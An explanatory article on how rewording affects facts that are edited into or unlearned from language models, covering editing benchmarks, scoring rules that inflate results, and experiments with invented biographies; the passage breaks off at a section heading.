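# How rewording affects facts inserted into or removed from language models

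## Facts, wordings and the ways a model's knowledge is changed

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Training also leaves facts somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make it up, so it can answer that the capital of France is Paris without looking anything up.

Developers and researchers often want to change one such fact, or a whole body of them, but a change made in one wording may not hold in others. A model trained on a new sentence until it completes that sentence perfectly can still fail when someone asks about the same fact in other words. Similarly, after an attempt to remove a fact, a model may stop giving it in answer to one question but still give it in answer to another.

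People want such changes for different reasons. The usual reason for editing is that facts go out of date or were wrong to begin with, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case. Privacy law is another reason. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask an organisation to correct or delete personal data, and *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examines what that requires of a trained model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists erasure among the data protection rights that people use most.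 Some knowledge is hazardous, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build models that lack it. Safety researchers also plant false facts to see how a model behaves when it treats them as true, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such facts take hold.

### How a model learns from text

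A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training nudges the weights so that the token that really does come next gets a higher one. This is next-token prediction. To score a longer stretch of text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens or, since the products get very small, adds their logarithms:

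log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The sum is the text's log-probability. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

Suppose a model is trained on the invented fact "The Tarn Bridge was designed by Ilse Marrow", and each of the two names is one token. Before training, the model might give "Ilse" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "The Tarn Bridge was designed by", and "Marrow" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "The Tarn Bridge was designed by Ilse". The log-probability of the full name is then about −16.1. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.9, the log-probability rises to about −0.8.

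Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, when the model learns to predict the next token of a huge corpus. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, without aiming to compete with the best models of that size. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It usually maximises the same kind of sum, sometimes counting only the tokens of an answer and not those of the question.

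Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which takes fewer. It freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices' shorter dimension (the "rank") is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adding BA to W₀ permanently after training produces a model that runs exactly as fast as the original.

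### One fact in several wordings

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tarn Bridge, designer, Ilse Marrow). Many sentences and questions can express the same triple. Any of them that is not in the training text can serve as a probe question, which tests whether the model has the fact.

| Form | Text | Expected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training sentence | The Tarn Bridge was designed by … | Ilse Marrow |
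| Same-order rewording | The designer of the Tarn Bridge was … | Ilse Marrow |
| Direct question | Who designed the Tarn Bridge? | Ilse Marrow |
| Consequence | Whose drawings did the builders of the Tarn Bridge follow? | Ilse Marrow's |
| Reversed form | Ilse Marrow designed the … | Tarn Bridge |

The same-order rewording is a paraphrase, which expresses the fact in different words without adding information. Inferring the consequence takes a little background knowledge about how bridges are built. The reversed form follows by logic alone, provided that Marrow designed nothing else, but its verb must change too. The definition in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) pairs each relation with its inverse, so "was designed by" becomes "designed". Swapping only the names would mean that the bridge designed Marrow.

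Someone who knows the fact finds all five lines about equally easy, but for a model they differ in difficulty. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented passages into a model's pretraining data and tracked the log-probability of the missing phrase in several kinds of unfinished sentence. The log-probability rose most for sentences taken word for word from the passage, less for paraphrases, and least for sentences that combined several statements from the passage.

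Chaining two facts can be far harder than recalling either. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion weights on biomedical and academic facts that were new to the models. The models recalled more than 97% of the facts when asked directly, but scored between about 5% and 18% on questions that chained two of them. In the Tarn Bridge example, this would mean training a model on who designed the bridge and, separately, on where Ilse Marrow grew up, then asking in which town the bridge's designer grew up. Recalling a fact in reverse is harder still. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that the right name was no more likely than a random one, and in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) still measured accuracy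 near 0% after standard next-token training.

Models can mostly reason about such facts when the facts are in the prompt, but they have trouble when they must recall them from their weights. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote invented facts into a model and asked about each in five ways. One fact concerned Zorvathine, a metal that melts when its temperature drops below −10 °C. An easy question asks what happens to Zorvathine below that temperature, while a harder one asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model that answers the vessel question by stating the melting point has repeated the fact without using it. As a control, the researchers put the fact into the prompt of the original, unmodified model. It gave acceptable answers to 91% of their questions under lenient grading,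 compared with 4% without the fact.

### Why predicting a sentence is not knowing the fact

Training a model on "The Tarn Bridge was designed by Ilse Marrow" teaches it to give the name a high probability after those exact words. The model could do this by linking Marrow to the bridge and to the idea of designing, which would also make her name likely after other wordings. Or it could link her name only to that sequence of words. The loss, the prediction error that training reduces, can be the same in both cases.

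Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*, distinguish verbatim memorization, the exact reproduction of training text, from factual memorization, the ability to answer questions about its content in new words. They trained models on made-up events and found that terse lists of the facts improved question answering least, while varied documents about the same events improved it more.

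The clearest demonstration is in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), where Jang, Kim and Lee fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-410M, on invented countries and capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the facts they tested, but it never produced the capital when given the list item "- Capital of X:". Training it four times as long did not help. A second model had the same training, but had earlier been trained on other facts in five formats, such as questions and dialogue. It got 97.7% right on the list form, although its training had not included that form either.

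It is hard to guess which rewordings will fail. The model without the earlier practice scored 89.5% on "The city that is the capital of X is" but only 3.9% on "X's capital is", although the second looks like the milder change. Jang and colleagues trace this to the last few words before the answer. Requests worked more often when they repeated more of the training sentence's closing words. When the researchers replaced the model's hidden state at that point (the internal numbers from which it computes the next token) with the state that the training wording produces, accuracy on the list form rose from 0% to 96.3%. The capitals were therefore already in the weights, but the model had failed to retrieve them when given the reworded request.

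Dai and colleagues got a similar but weaker result with their chained questions. Copying a model's own representation of an entity from one layer to another multiplied accuracy by two to six, though they picked the best layers after seeing the results.

It is less clear how far the list-form collapse applies to a commercial assistant. Jang and colleagues repeated the central finding in other small models, none with more than about 1.5 billion weights. An assistant has been trained on questions and answers in a wide range of layouts, so it probably resembles their second model more than their first, but even the second model scored only 16.5% on "X's capital is".

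A model may also answer yes-or-no questions differently from open ones. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned models from four families on paraphrases of invented facts. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, but the training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the gap. The researchers then rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and continued training. Suppose a correction like this changes the designer of the Tarn Bridge from Ilse Marrow to Piers Lowe. The model would name Lowe when asked who designed the bridge, but it could still say yes when asked whether Marrow designed it, and also say yes when asked about Lowe.

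### Putting a fact in

The most basic way to add a fact to a model is to include it in the pretraining corpus, from which the model learns most of its other facts. Chang and colleagues did this on a small scale. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model with openly available training data and checkpoints, and replaced a little of the ordinary text with an invented passage every 100 steps. Only people who control pretraining, or who can get a page into the corpus, can use this method.

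Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it. The training text can be one sentence repeated many times (repeated-statement training) or many different texts that express the fact, such as rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences (varied-example training). O'Neill and colleagues tried both. In their main experiments, they trained a new LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the model before moving to the next. Slocum and colleagues tested synthetic document finetuning, which goes further by training the model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

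The remaining route is knowledge editing, which changes the weights directly. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, an edit turns the triple (h, r, t) into (h, r, t\*), for example (Tarn Bridge, designer, Ilse Marrow) into (Tarn Bridge, designer, Piers Lowe), and should leave the designers of all other bridges unchanged. "Locate-then-edit" methods look for the weights that seem to carry the fact and alter only those. Other methods train a separate editor model to compute the change. Other systems leave the original weights unchanged and keep new facts in added parameters or in an outside store, which the model consults when it gets a question. Ren and colleagues found that a simple system of this last kind did better than every weight-editing method they tried.

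### Taking a fact out

A developer who does not want a model to learn something can leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. In the stricter version of their filter, they dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. In a more selective step, they used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that frontier developers increasingly filter their pretraining data, and that the main difficulty is labelling so much text accurately. Wording affects filtering too, because a keyword filter for "Tarn Bridge" will let through a page about Marrow's stone crossing above the tarn.

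Filtering can't change a model that already exists unless its developer pretrains it again. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces the chosen knowledge. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which guarantee that the model behaves as though it had never seen the data, from approximate ones, which suppress the data's influence but may leave traces. Full retraining is the safest way to meet a legal request for erasure, but it is very expensive, and the French data protection authority accepts that a company may in principle refuse a request because of the cost.

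Glarou and Jaggi (2026) point out in *DETER* that approximate unlearning takes less compute, but further fine-tuning can quickly undo it, while filtering holds up better. They also tested a method in between, in which they filtered medical text out of the corpus and repeatedly pushed the model away from predicting such text during pretraining. At 1 billion weights, their model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone to match one trained on the unfiltered corpus.

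Fine-tuning is a deliberate attack, whereas rewording a prompt takes no effort, and an ordinary user may do it by accident. A model trained to forget the Tarn Bridge might answer "I don't know" to "Who designed the Tarn Bridge?" but still complete "The designer of the Tarn Bridge was" with Marrow's name. A developer who tested only the question would wrongly conclude that the fact had been removed.

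## How robustness to rewording is measured

Researchers measure robustness to rewording by asking a changed model probe questions and counting its successes. The resulting percentage depends equally on the questions and on what counts as a success.

### Efficacy, paraphrase score and specificity

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, defined most of the scores now in use and built a benchmark for them, CounterFact. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true fact with a false one that the model starts out finding much less likely. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. After the edit, the researchers compare the probabilities of the new and the old answer:

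- Efficacy = share of edits with P(new | editing prompt) > P(old | editing prompt)
- Paraphrase score = share of reworded prompts with P(new | reworded prompt) > P(old | reworded prompt)
- Specificity = share of neighbouring prompts with P(old | neighbouring prompt) > P(new | neighbouring prompt)

A neighbouring prompt is about a different subject that shares the edited fact's original answer. Suppose Ilse Marrow designed both the Tarn Bridge and the Fell Bridge, and an edit changes the Tarn Bridge's designer to Piers Lowe. When prompted for the Fell Bridge's designer, the model should still assign a higher probability to Marrow than to Lowe.

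The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

Score = 3 / (1/efficacy + 1/paraphrase score + 1/specificity)

A single low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on single CounterFact statements, efficacy was 100%, the paraphrase score 96.6% and specificity 10.3%. The ordinary average of these is 69%, but the harmonic mean is 25.5%. The model had come to favour the new answer for almost any similar subject, though anyone who saw only the first two scores would think it had learned the fact robustly.

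The other standard benchmark, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers. Its scoring is stricter because the new answer must be the most probable of all possible answers, not just more probable than the old one. The same rule is used for the paraphrase score, which tests a reworded question. Specificity is the model's accuracy on an unrelated question. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, still used the four CounterFact scores, and *MetaKE* (2026) describes both benchmarks in its test set-up.

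The CounterFact benchmark has two rewordings per record, made by filling in sentence templates that people wrote. The Gazi University edit uses "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and one of its rewordings is "Gazi University is headquartered in". In the zsRE benchmark, only 30% of the questions came with paraphrases. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) generated more by machine-translating questions into German and back, which gave 25 candidates for each question. It kept only the candidates that its model already answered the same way as the original question.

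### Three rules for success

CounterFact and zsRE use different rules for success, and an ordinary user would apply a third, which is whether the model writes the new answer. Suppose someone tries a reworded prompt after the edit to the Tarn Bridge. The model gives Lowe a probability of 0.04, Marrow 0.03 and a third engineer, Edda Quill, 0.20, the highest of any answer.

| Rule | What happens | Result |
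| --- | --- | --- |
| New answer more probable than old | 0.04 is more than 0.03 | Pass |
| New answer ranked first | Quill's 0.20 is higher | Fail |
| New answer generated | The model writes "Edda Quill" | Fail |

The last row applies if the model always writes the most probable continuation. If it instead picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it would name Lowe about once in 25 tries.

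A badly damaged model can score well under the first rule. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, GPT-J fine-tuned on 10,000 CounterFact edits scored 99.4% on efficacy and 77.0% on paraphrases, but it could no longer write normal text. Its fluency score, which drops when text repeats itself, had fallen from 622 to 294. The group's earlier editing method, ROME, is designed for one fact at a time. After 10,000 edits it scored about 50% on efficacy, paraphrases and specificity, roughly what choosing at random between the old and new answers would score.

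Even before editing, GPT-J assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one for 15.2% of the editing prompts and 17.7% of the rewordings, so an unedited model scores above zero under this rule.

### ParaRel and the ladder of probe questions

CounterFact's templates come from ParaRel, a dataset that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built to study unedited models in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). Its 328 templates, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is native to Y", cover 38 relations. Experts collected templates from earlier datasets and Wikipedia, added their own and threw out the ones they could not agree on. The tested models, such as BERT, fill in a blank instead of continuing a text, and had to choose from a list of possible answers.

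ParaRel's main measure, consistency, is the share of template pairs that get the same answer. A relation with n templates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight templates form 28 pairs. If seven templates get one answer and the eighth gets another, 7 of the 28 pairs disagree and consistency is 75%.

The best model, BERT-large, scored 61.1% overall, with 92% on capitals and 44% on ownership. It gave Adriaan Pauw's birthplace as Amsterdam when the template used "was born in", Madagascar when it used "is native to", and Luxembourg with a third wording.

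Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings the researchers show. When they trained a smaller BERT model purely to give matching answers, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8% but its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

Researchers who insert facts now often use a ladder of probe questions that goes beyond paraphrase:

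1. The exact sentence, which shows whether the training or edit worked at all.
2. A paraphrase.
3. An application, where the model must use the fact without being asked to state it. CounterFact has prompts of this kind, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by", which the model should continue with something in Glasgow. After ROME had moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that its surroundings included Loch Lomond.
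4. A composition, which combines the fact with another one. In an example from *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world. If someone then asks which country the tallest building is in, the answer should be France.

Other tests use negated sentences, challenge a planted belief or, after unlearning, check the knowledge that the model should keep.

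Failures on tests that require reasoning are harder to interpret, because the model may have the fact but be unable to reason from it. A control like O'Neill and colleagues', which puts the fact in the unmodified model's prompt, helps to distinguish a missing fact from a failure of reasoning.

### Strict and lenient grading

Researchers also have to decide which answers to accept. A strict grader might accept only the exact string "Piers Lowe" and reject "It was the engineer P. Lowe", while a lenient one might accept any sign that the model leans towards Lowe.

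Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* how much strict and lenient grading can differ. They gave an unedited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,000 prompts from a version of CounterFact and had another model judge whether its answers agreed with the dataset. Among the answers that agreed, only 35.7% passed the strict test of matching the expected string exactly, while 97.6% passed the lenient test, which requires the right answer to be more probable than one particular wrong answer. Among the answers that did not agree, none passed the strict test, but 81.2% passed the lenient one.

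A test can also count a fact as known if the model answers correctly for at least one wording, or only if it does so for every wording. BERT-large gave the right answer to at least one ParaRel template for 65.7% of facts, but to every template for only 29.5%. The model could therefore produce the other 36.2% in some wordings but not in others. This difference probably slightly overstates the model's sensitivity to wording, since a model that chooses from a short list of answers will sometimes be right by luck.

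### Teacher forcing and "The Mirage of Model Editing"

Most answers are several tokens long, and many editing studies score them by teacher forcing. The scoring program appends the correct answer to the question and checks, at each position, whether the model ranks the correct token first, given the correct tokens before it. Suppose an edit is meant to change the designer of the Tarn Bridge from Ilse Marrow to Piers Lowe. After the question "Who designed the Tarn Bridge?", the edited model still ranks "Ilse" first, but it ranks "Lowe" first when given "Piers". It gets one of the two tokens right and scores 50%. If it generated its own answer, it would write "Ilse Marrow" and score zero.

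Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and similar practices inflate results. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets, and used editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7b-chat the same questions after editing and let it answer normally, the average success rate was 38.5%. Rates for individual methods ranged from 61.1% for fine-tuning to 1.2% for GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights.

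The new benchmark was not the main cause, because results fell on the older ones too. These are the averages over six editing methods and three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, with one edit at a time:

| Benchmark | Original question, editing-style scoring | Original question, realistic scoring | Reworded question, editing-style scoring | Reworded question, realistic scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
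| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 77.9% | 35.1% |

Under realistic scoring, rewording lowers scores on zsRE and QAEdit by less than 4 points. This small drop doesn't show that wording matters little, because realistic scoring puts an instruction to answer the question before every question, so even the "original" question no longer appears exactly as it did in the edit.

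The CounterFact row also shows how much the rule for success matters. Meng and colleagues reported paraphrase scores of 96.4% and 99.1% for ROME, counting an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one. Yang and colleagues counted matching tokens and got between 42% and 47% for ROME, even with teacher forcing. They used newer models and a revised version of ROME, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

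To find the source of the inflation, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the scoring at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions in their original wording. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, MEMIT is the successor to ROME, and WISE stores new facts in a separate memory.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
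| Editing-style | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instruction added before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Answer no longer cut to the correct length | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered the first four methods' scores by 8 to 25 points. Letting the model decide when to stop lowered them more, by 17 to 37 points. But the size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes are made. For example, without the added instruction, removing teacher forcing made no difference to FT-M.

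Some of the failures in the last row contain the correct fact. Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept going, and the judging model had instructions to mark repeated answers as wrong. For example, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model wrote Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name three times. The last row measures whether the model gives a usable answer, but the row above it is a better guide to whether the model can recall the fact at all. In that row, ROME and the two methods before and after it in the table still score between 70% and 78%.

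When the researchers made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, the average success rate under realistic scoring was far lower, at about 10%.

### Problems with measuring specificity

Paraphrase scores mean little without a good measure of specificity, which is whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged. A model edited to name Piers Lowe as the designer of one bridge would get a perfect paraphrase score even if it then named him as the designer of every bridge. The original zsRE measure of specificity is weak because it uses random unrelated questions. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, every editing method scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on it, and the unedited model scored 24.2%.

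CounterFact's neighbouring prompts are harder, and *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) describes an even harder version. It puts the edited statement before the neighbouring prompt, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in", which makes the model more likely to repeat "Rome".

Liu and colleagues argue that all such tests share a deeper flaw, because they compare the edited model's answers with an answer key instead of with its answers before the edit. The key matched Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer before any edit on only about 33% of the zsRE specificity questions. Teacher forcing hid the mismatch because it supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer, and a model given "Massachusetts" is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The unedited model got 40.6% of answer tokens right on the questions where it agreed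 with the key, and 37.6% where it did not.

An edited model can score higher on specificity than the original. After 2,000 zsRE edits with a method called PMET, the specificity score rose from 38.6% to 47.8%, but the model's most probable next token stayed the same for only 13.1% of the unrelated questions. The edits may have made the model give short answers in the style of the dataset, which would raise the score while changing its behaviour almost everywhere.

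Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's outputs before and after the edit. Their simplest measure takes the k most probable next tokens after a question in each version of the model:

Overlap = (number of tokens in both lists) / k

They tested it by varying how strongly MEMIT protects other knowledge, over a 10,000-fold range. CounterFact's usual specificity score moved only between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the overlap for k = 1 moved between 74.1% and 95.4%. They also ranked ten editing methods on both benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ averaged 0.10 for the old specificity measures and 0.82 for the new ones.

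This is good evidence that the old measures miss a lot, but the new ones measure changes in behaviour, which are not always changes in knowledge. They use only the first token after the question, so they count a change from "The designer was Marrow" to "Marrow designed it" as damage, although both answers state the same fact.

### Are the rewordings different enough?

Many test rewordings stay close to the original. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) gives a CounterFact record in which "Selma Kurz was employed in" becomes "Selma Kurz took up work in". People wrote CounterFact's templates, but machine-made rewordings are often just as close. For QAEdit, GPT-4 changed "To whom was Grete Stern married?" to "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"

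The researchers discarded back-translated questions that changed the model's answer. This removed bad translations, but it must also have removed some good ones that were hard for the model. Some odd rewordings still remain in zsRE. One record rewords a question about the year the Panzer 58 was commissioned as "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" A model that fails on this may be reacting to a change of meaning rather than of wording.

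But even small changes in wording can cause failures. When two ParaRel templates differed only in syntax, BERT-large gave the same answer just 67.5% of the time. Jang and colleagues' model nearly always failed on "X's capital is". GRACE's score fell by more than half when Yang and colleagues added an instruction without changing the question.

The bigger weakness is probably that the rewordings lack variety. CounterFact's are all sentences to complete, and those in zsRE and QAEdit are all questions. So a low paraphrase score is strong evidence that a change is fragile, but a high score is little evidence that the change holds in other formats. The tests also use very few rewordings. ParaRel has more than eight templates per relation on average, enough to identify facts that survive many wordings, while CounterFact has two rewordings per edit and zsRE has one.

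## Training from scratch with one description per fact or many

When a model trained on web text gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, nobody can tell whether it learned the answer from a biography or from the same question in its training data. Researchers can remove this doubt by inventing facts, controlling every sentence that expresses them and training a new model only on those sentences. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, and several later experiments reuse their design.

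### One biography or five

Each invented person has a unique full name and six attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. A program picks the values at random, except the city of work, which is where the employer has its headquarters. It then writes a biography with one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. For example, the birth date can follow "was born on" or "came into this world on." In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography, the attributes always come in the same order, and the full name appears only in the first sentence, with a pronoun in the others.

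Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights on these biographies alone, until it predicted the attributes from the preceding text with well over 99% accuracy. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it with the same six questions about the other half and accepted only exact answers. The training data had included these people's biographies hundreds of times but no questions about them.

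When the training data had one biography per person, the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly. The number of training steps was the same in both cases, so the gain did not come from extra training. The model saw each of the five versions about a fifth as often as it saw the single version.

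Even the 9.7% comes largely from one attribute. In the basic data, the birth date always directly follows the name, and the model got 33% of the birth dates right. That leaves an average of about 5% for the other five attributes. For comparison, always answering "New York, NY" would get 13.7% of the work cities right.

Unfamiliar wording can't explain the failure. The training data covered 100,000 people with about 50 templates per attribute, so each way of stating a birth date appeared in roughly 2,000 descriptions, but each person was described only once.

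### Rewording, reordering and repeated names

The jump from 9.7% to 96.6% combines two changes, which Allen-Zhu and Li also tested separately:

| Biographies per person | Wording | Sentence order | Correct answers about held-out people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | One version | Same for everyone | 9.7% |
| One | One version | Shuffled once per person | 4.4% |
| Five | Reworded each time | Same for everyone | 41% |
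| Five | Same six sentences | Shuffled each time | 70% |
| Five | Reworded each time | Shuffled each time | 96.6% |

Reordering the same sentences helped more than rewording them in a fixed order. Suppose Forger's biography always gives her birth date, university and field of study before her employer, Meta Platforms. The model can learn to predict "Meta Platforms" from those earlier details, without linking it to her name. Shuffling the sentences removes this shortcut because the employer sometimes comes before the other details, whereas rewording alone keeps them in the same order.

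Shuffling each biography once doesn't remove the shortcut, because each person still has only one biography and so only one order. The shuffle also moves most birth dates away from the name, which probably explains why accuracy fell from 9.7% to 4.4%.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this account with biographies in which some attributes came in pairs. The birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the field of study, and the employer before the work city, but the order of the pairs varied. How well they could read a birth city from the model's internal activations depended heavily on whether the birth date had already appeared, and the same was true of the other pairs. Giving each person more biographies weakened this dependence but did not remove it.

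Replacing the pronouns with the person's full name also improved accuracy. This puts the name next to every attribute, so the model can rely less on the rest of the biography. A model's ability to recall a fact in new wordings therefore depends on the text around the fact in training as well as on how the fact is phrased.

### Where the model stores an attribute

Under the shortcut explanation, an attribute that training has linked to the person's name should be detectable in the model's activations as soon as the name appears. If the model instead relies on the preceding sentences, the attribute should be detectable only after them.

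To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the pretrained model, apart from a small adjustment to how it represents input tokens, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a person's attributes from the last layer's activations. They applied the probe just before each of the six attributes in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time at the earlier points, but 99.5% of the time directly before the employer's name. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it identified all six attributes almost perfectly at the first point, before the text had given any of them.

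In a second test, they gave the model only the person's full name. This is closer to a question, which includes a name but not the opening sentences of a biography. Across the training sets, the classifier's accuracy on names alone closely followed the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions.

A classifier's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the information could be present in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. But Allen-Zhu and Li also let the classifier's training slightly adjust the main body of the model, and this did not significantly raise the classifier's accuracy. Fine-tuning on questions, which can change the model much more, failed in the same cases.

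Allen-Zhu and Li found that the problem also affects a model like BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it rather than only those before it. The model did well on birth dates and fields of study but poorly on the other attributes, even when the biographies varied. When "Bellevue" is hidden in "Bellevue, WA", the easiest clue is the state abbreviation next to it, so the model learns to link the city to the state instead of to the person.

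### Why questions in later fine-tuning do not repair the storage

With the basic data, fine-tuning every weight gave nearly perfect answers about the people in the fine-tuning set but very few correct answers about anyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li tried many fine-tuning settings and a model of 682 million weights trained on each biography about 1,350 times, but accuracy on other people stayed low. LoRA, which changes a model much less, improved accuracy only slightly, so fine-tuning had not simply erased the biographies.

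The classifier results suggest a reason. Pretraining taught the model to produce Forger's employer from the sentences that come before it, but a question about her employer contains her name and not those sentences. Fine-tuning on the question can link her employer to her name, but it doesn't link other people's employers to their names. A developer would have to include questions about everyone, which amounts to teaching all the facts again.

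The same questions help much more when they come earlier. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed them into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about held-out people, for whom it had seen only a biography, even with one biography per person. Questions and answers made up 80% of the training text. The model first learned the facts in the questions, then learned to connect them to the same people's biographies. This carried over to the held-out people.

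Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found a similar difference in larger models that had already been trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned three models of 2.8 to 4 billion weights on biographies of 10,000 invented people, again with questions about half of them. Mixing the questions with the biographies raised accuracy on the other half by more than 38 points compared with adding the questions afterwards, although the models stored the biographies successfully either way.

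Zhang and colleagues then compared the activations that a biography and a question produce for the same fact. Recall usually failed when the two differed by more than a certain amount. For one attribute in a Llama model, the difference was below this threshold for 76% of people after mixed training, compared with 20% after training in two stages. The researchers argue that mixed training has to reduce the errors on both kinds of text at once, which pushes the model towards a single internal form of the fact. When the questions come later, nothing in the first stage pushes the model towards a form that works for answering them.

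But some facts learned by rote become usable after brief fine-tuning. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) took pretrained models and trained them on invented pairs of names, such as a person's and their mother's, joined by a meaningless symbol. After 20 passes over 100 pairs for each of five relations, a model of 1.5 billion weights correctly answered 36% of ordinary-language prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned it for one pass on half of the pairs, using one ordinary wording per relation, and its accuracy on ten other wordings rose to 76%.

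More repetition even improved accuracy on new wordings. For pairs of books and authors, accuracy after fine-tuning was 35% if the model had first been trained on the pairs for three passes, and 98% if it had been trained for ten. Wu and colleagues saw large gains from the fine-tuning step in all eight models they tested, which had 1 to 14 billion weights.

These results are probably compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's. Wu and colleagues' training texts contained only two names and a symbol, so the model could predict the answer only from the symbol and the first of the two names, which also appears in the question. Their models had also learned from web text what a question about someone's mother means. Repetition may do the most damage when the surrounding text contains an easier clue than the name.

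### How varied text about some people helps with others

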